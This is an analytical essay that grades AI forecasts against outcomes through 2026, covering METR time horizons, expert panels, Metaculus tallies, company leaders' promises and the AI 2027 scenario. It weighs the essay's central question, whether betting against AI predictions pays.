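In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This happened in 2026. Although the event came 14 years before the deadline, the forecast is a poor example of underprediction because the median expert considered the event more likely than not. The forecast's Brier score is a respectable (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

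A later forecast by the panel's superforecasters is a better example. According to Williams, they gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The Riemann proof gives them a score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. They had the advantage of knowing how much AI had already achieved that year. Still, as with the Olympiad forecasts, one miss cannot show that the probability was unreasonable.

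Biosecurity experts underestimated what existing AI models could do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems, and they expected this around 2030. AI had already done it in early 2025. Testing the existing models would have been enough to avoid this mistake, even without a better theory of AI progress.

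Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. According to 80,000 Hours, a group who expected rapid progress in AI predicted at the start of 2025 that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would grow two-and-a-half-fold, to $16 billion. It grew almost fivefold, to $30 billion.

### Time horizons

Many recent forecasts are about time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR measures. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. If a model has a 50% time horizon of five hours, it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take an expert five hours. The 80% time horizon is shorter, because the model has to be more reliable.

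On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published a forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon measured so far, at about five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

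Within weeks, METR estimated that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra judged the January forecast much too low and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and on the old trend the time horizon would have grown from five hours to about six and a half in that time. Since the interval includes that value, the estimate alone is not enough to show that progress had become faster than the trend. Cotra had other reasons for the change of mind. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than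 eight hours. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra's second forecast shows how little confidence a well-informed person could have in a trend that had held for six years. It can't prove the first forecast wrong, because it was also a forecast.

The expert panel made similar predictions in the April and May survey. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. These forecasts were close to the trend but slightly below it, since doubling at the old rate would have given a little under four hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was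 above the public's median for December and within half an hour of the other two. The median superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expected it in 2030.

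## The case for the rule: failed promises and forecasts that were too fast

MATH, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems became famous examples because AI did better on them than people expected. Few people mention the robustness benchmark from the same Hypermind contest as MATH, on which AI did worse than forecast. Examples selected this way cannot show that forecasts are usually too slow, and defenders of the rule can respond with their own list of confident predictions about AI that failed.

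Some people who expect AI to transform the world still defend the rule, but apply it only until superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives. Until then, they argue, people who follow AI closely overrate how likely any particular event is and how much it would change. Someone in 2021 who saw a demonstration of today's coding agents, and learned that any business could buy access to them, would probably have expected much larger economic effects than have occurred. People who hold this view expect life to seem normal and then change very suddenly.

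Critics reply that the effects are not so small, since AI companies' revenue had already reached about 0.4% of US GDP and was growing fast. They also disagree about what counts as nothing happening. It could mean that nothing departs from existing trends, but some people who read it that way think those trends lead to something extremely dramatic within about a decade. The exception for superintelligence makes the argument hard to refute, because it leaves out the event that would matter most. We can still check whether AI events have happened less often than people forecast.

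### Five failed promises

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks this forecast as missed. The number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. These figures show that the advice was bad, but they do not directly test the forecast, because hospitals could need more radiologists even if software read some scans more accurately.

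Elon Musk has predicted self-driving cars almost every year since 2015, usually for the following year or the end of the current one. In April 2019, he told investors to expect more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none that year. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, did bring driverless taxis to several American cities, so the technology arrived, but later and on a smaller scale than Musk had predicted. Anyone who bet against his deadline each year would have won many times in a row.

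Musk also wrote in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, but notes that AI's abilities are too uneven to compare easily with a person's. In 2025 Musk predicted a system "smarter than any human at anything" that year or, failing that, "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026.

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that it "may" be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, but many people later left out the "may" when repeating this.

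Whether the first part came true depends on whose code you count. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction for the whole industry, and Claude gave it an F. It estimated that AI had written 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but this estimate is far below the predicted 90%.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* uses the more generous reading of Amodei's prediction, that he meant Anthropic alone. It estimates that a little over seven months after the prediction, AI wrote about 50% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. By then, Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams". In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the head of Anthropic's coding product put the company-wide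 share at "pretty much 100%". But Stan (2026) reports in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* that the share of production code was 80% in June. Either the January figure was too high or it included code that never went into production.

Anthropic finally reported in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed to its codebase. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) dates that figure to September 2026, 18 months after the prediction. Each engineer was then adding more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Redwood Research points out that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value, which raises AI's share without raising useful output by nearly as much. The increase in code therefore doesn't mean that engineers had become 45 times as productive.

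Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as another miss, but a lenient judge might not. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that agents for everyday tasks such as booking travel struggled to find users in 2025. Still, Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September. By late 2026, Altman's description clearly fitted at least one company, Anthropic.

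Amodei's prediction therefore came true about a year late on the generous reading, and Altman's came true late, at least in software. Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human has not come true, nor has the prediction that hospitals could do without new radiologists. Someone who bet against the original deadlines would probably have won all five bets, since a prediction that comes true late still loses. The profit is less clear. Few people believed Musk's deadlines, so "No" might have cost 95 cents or more per dollar of payout.

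### How people choose the promises

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 predictions by September 2026, and only one of the five, an Olympiad gold by 2025, had come true. But the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, and its list includes four of the five promises above. People get attention by predicting that something dramatic will happen soon, while those who think a technology is impossible or centuries away seldom publish a date.

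Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 and acknowledges the same problem with them. Taylor calls them a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be the ones who expect striking progress. Nine of the predictions were too fast, one was too slow (Taylor's own, about whether AI could solve a word puzzle), one was partly right, and one was correct. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, who expected that no system would manage more than four tasks from a list of difficult ones by the end of the year.

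A bettor and a forecaster could judge one of the nine misses differently. In late 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, and his forecast's Brier score is 0.36, worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. In December of that year, a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of that kind, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026. Only McLau would have lost a bet on 2025, although his date was wrong by less than a year and the researchers' by about 28 years.

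Some bold predictions that Taylor listed as not yet due have since done better. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser expected models to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. If that means software tasks that take a person eight hours, the prediction came true at a 50% success rate, since METR estimates a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. At an 80% success rate, the best published result in May was only about three hours.

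### Tallies that count every question

A fairer test includes every question on a platform, whatever its outcome. In July 2021 a researcher did this for Metaculus, using the forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. Of these questions, 41 were about whether some development in AI would occur by a given date. The median probabilities implied that about 17.5 of them would end in "Yes", but only 11 did.

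If the probabilities were right and the questions independent, the expected number of "Yes" answers would be the sum of the probabilities, *p*, which is 17.5. The variance would be the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 8.3, giving a standard deviation of 2.9. Eleven is more than two standard deviations below 17.5, and the full calculation gives a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer.

But AI questions are not independent. Even a correlation of 0.05 between any two of the 41 questions would multiply the variance by about 1 + 40 × 0.05 = 3. The standard deviation would rise to 5, and the chance of 11 or fewer "Yes" answers to about 12%. The more cautious forecasters also did reasonably well. Probabilities at the 25th percentile of forecasters implied 13.7 "Yes" answers and a 25% chance of 11 or fewer.

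This is still the best evidence for the betting rule on AI. Thirty of the 41 questions, or 73%, ended in "No", coincidentally the same share as on Polymarket. If a market had priced "No" at the forecasters' average of 57 cents, buying it on every question would have gained about 16 cents a share. But all the questions lasted less than a year, and half lasted 77 days or less. Some questions of this kind ended in "No" because nobody had attempted the task, or because someone had met the technical conditions but had not submitted the result to a journal.

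The same study shows how a selected sample can mislead in the other direction. Metaculus also had 41 questions about when something would happen in AI. Seven had been settled, six of them earlier than the median forecast. Such a question can only be settled once the event happens, so the late ones were still open, and the six early results are not strong evidence that forecasters were too slow. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by then. Even using the lowest probability in each range, they should have expected nearly six of those 11 to happen, but only four had.

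Even this tally was not quite complete, because many AI questions were past their deadlines but still unsettled. The person who had written many of them promised to settle up to 40 within weeks, but had not done so eighteen months later.

A second study, from June 2023, examined a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, in which 69 of 111 AI questions had clear answers. Forecasters predicted quantities, such as a benchmark score, and the study checked the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles, and overall they were. But the overall result hid opposite errors, because forecasters underpredicted benchmark scores and overpredicted computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overpredicted economic measures, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

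This seems to support the view that AI advances quickly on tests but slowly in the world, though some of the questions measure AI's effects poorly. Some computing questions were about the world's leading supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. Counts of new papers over six months depend partly on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

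In the more recent AI Digest survey of 421 people, benchmark forecasts for 2025 were about right on average, but the median forecast for AI companies' revenue was $16 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. According to Epoch AI, the survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But tripling was the fastest growth many of them had in mind, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

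They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%, but the result was about 0.6%. Some of the highest forecasts came from people who expected job losses and fears about AI safety to get much more attention. Public concern did rise, but a forecast of no change would have been much closer than the median forecast.

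The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because the company removed the category. Someone who bet "No" on the other three would have lost each bet, though three related questions are weak evidence.

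The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This is much better than the one-in-five record on AI Forecast Ledger, presumably because the report's writers choose what to predict and have no reason to include only the most dramatic possibilities. They also grade their own predictions. The report doesn't give a probability for each prediction, so readers can't tell whether 23 misses are too many.

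### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding in 2027 and then rapidly improves itself into superintelligence. It is among the most aggressive detailed forecasts, so it is a good test of whether AI progress could be slower than enthusiasts expect and still count against the rule.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It compared actual and predicted progress on each quantity and found that, overall, AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The worst failure was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems. The project had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead,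 at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion.

The 65% figure depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. For coding time horizons, progress was at 104% of the pace implied by the group's forecasting model but only 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error. The group also scored badly on how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because its starting estimate was too high. In a reply about the grading, the group conceded that this may be unfairly harsh.

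A later update put the pace at 70–90%. Some of the improvement may be because the group stopped grading the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one about SWE-bench.

Someone who bet against the scenario's dated milestones would have won often, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that little was happening. At 65% of the predicted pace, and with no other change, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and finish by mid-2029.

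### Todd's reply

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too fast, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to 18 months.

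Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
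| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still too low, and Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so an AI that has just managed the first may soon manage the second.

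These comparisons are better evidence than a list of famous surprises, because the panel made its forecasts, most of them numerical, before the outcomes. But Todd chose which ones to discuss, and the date of the scoring favours the conclusion. A forecast for December 2026 can be proved too low in July, as the superforecasters' revenue forecast was, but it can't be proved too high until December. Todd's own median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of the year may turn out to be too high, but in October it did not yet count as a miss. The Metaculus questions about dates were distorted in the same way, because the early events were settled first.

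It does not account for the largest errors. The FrontierMath score was 62 points above Todd's forecast three months before the forecast date, and the LiveCodeBench Pro score was more than double the forecast a year early. But these two results are related, since better reasoning helps with both mathematics and programming. The comparison also covers a single period of unusually fast progress, while the 2021 Metaculus count covers an earlier, slower one, so both could be accurate for their own periods.

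Todd's verdict on company leaders also depends on which leaders and promises are included. Amodei's six-month prediction about code took 18 months to come true at Anthropic, which just fits the rule of thumb. Musk's one-year predictions about self-driving cars do not fit it at all. But Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in 2025 that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year or so. Marcus, who had been right about the difficult tasks, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and admits giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

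Todd and most other forecasters expected little to change in the wider economy, and they were right. In early 2025 Todd had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". By October 2026 AI had not had a large effect on GDP or employment, even though it had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems and the leading AI companies were earning several times as much as a year earlier.
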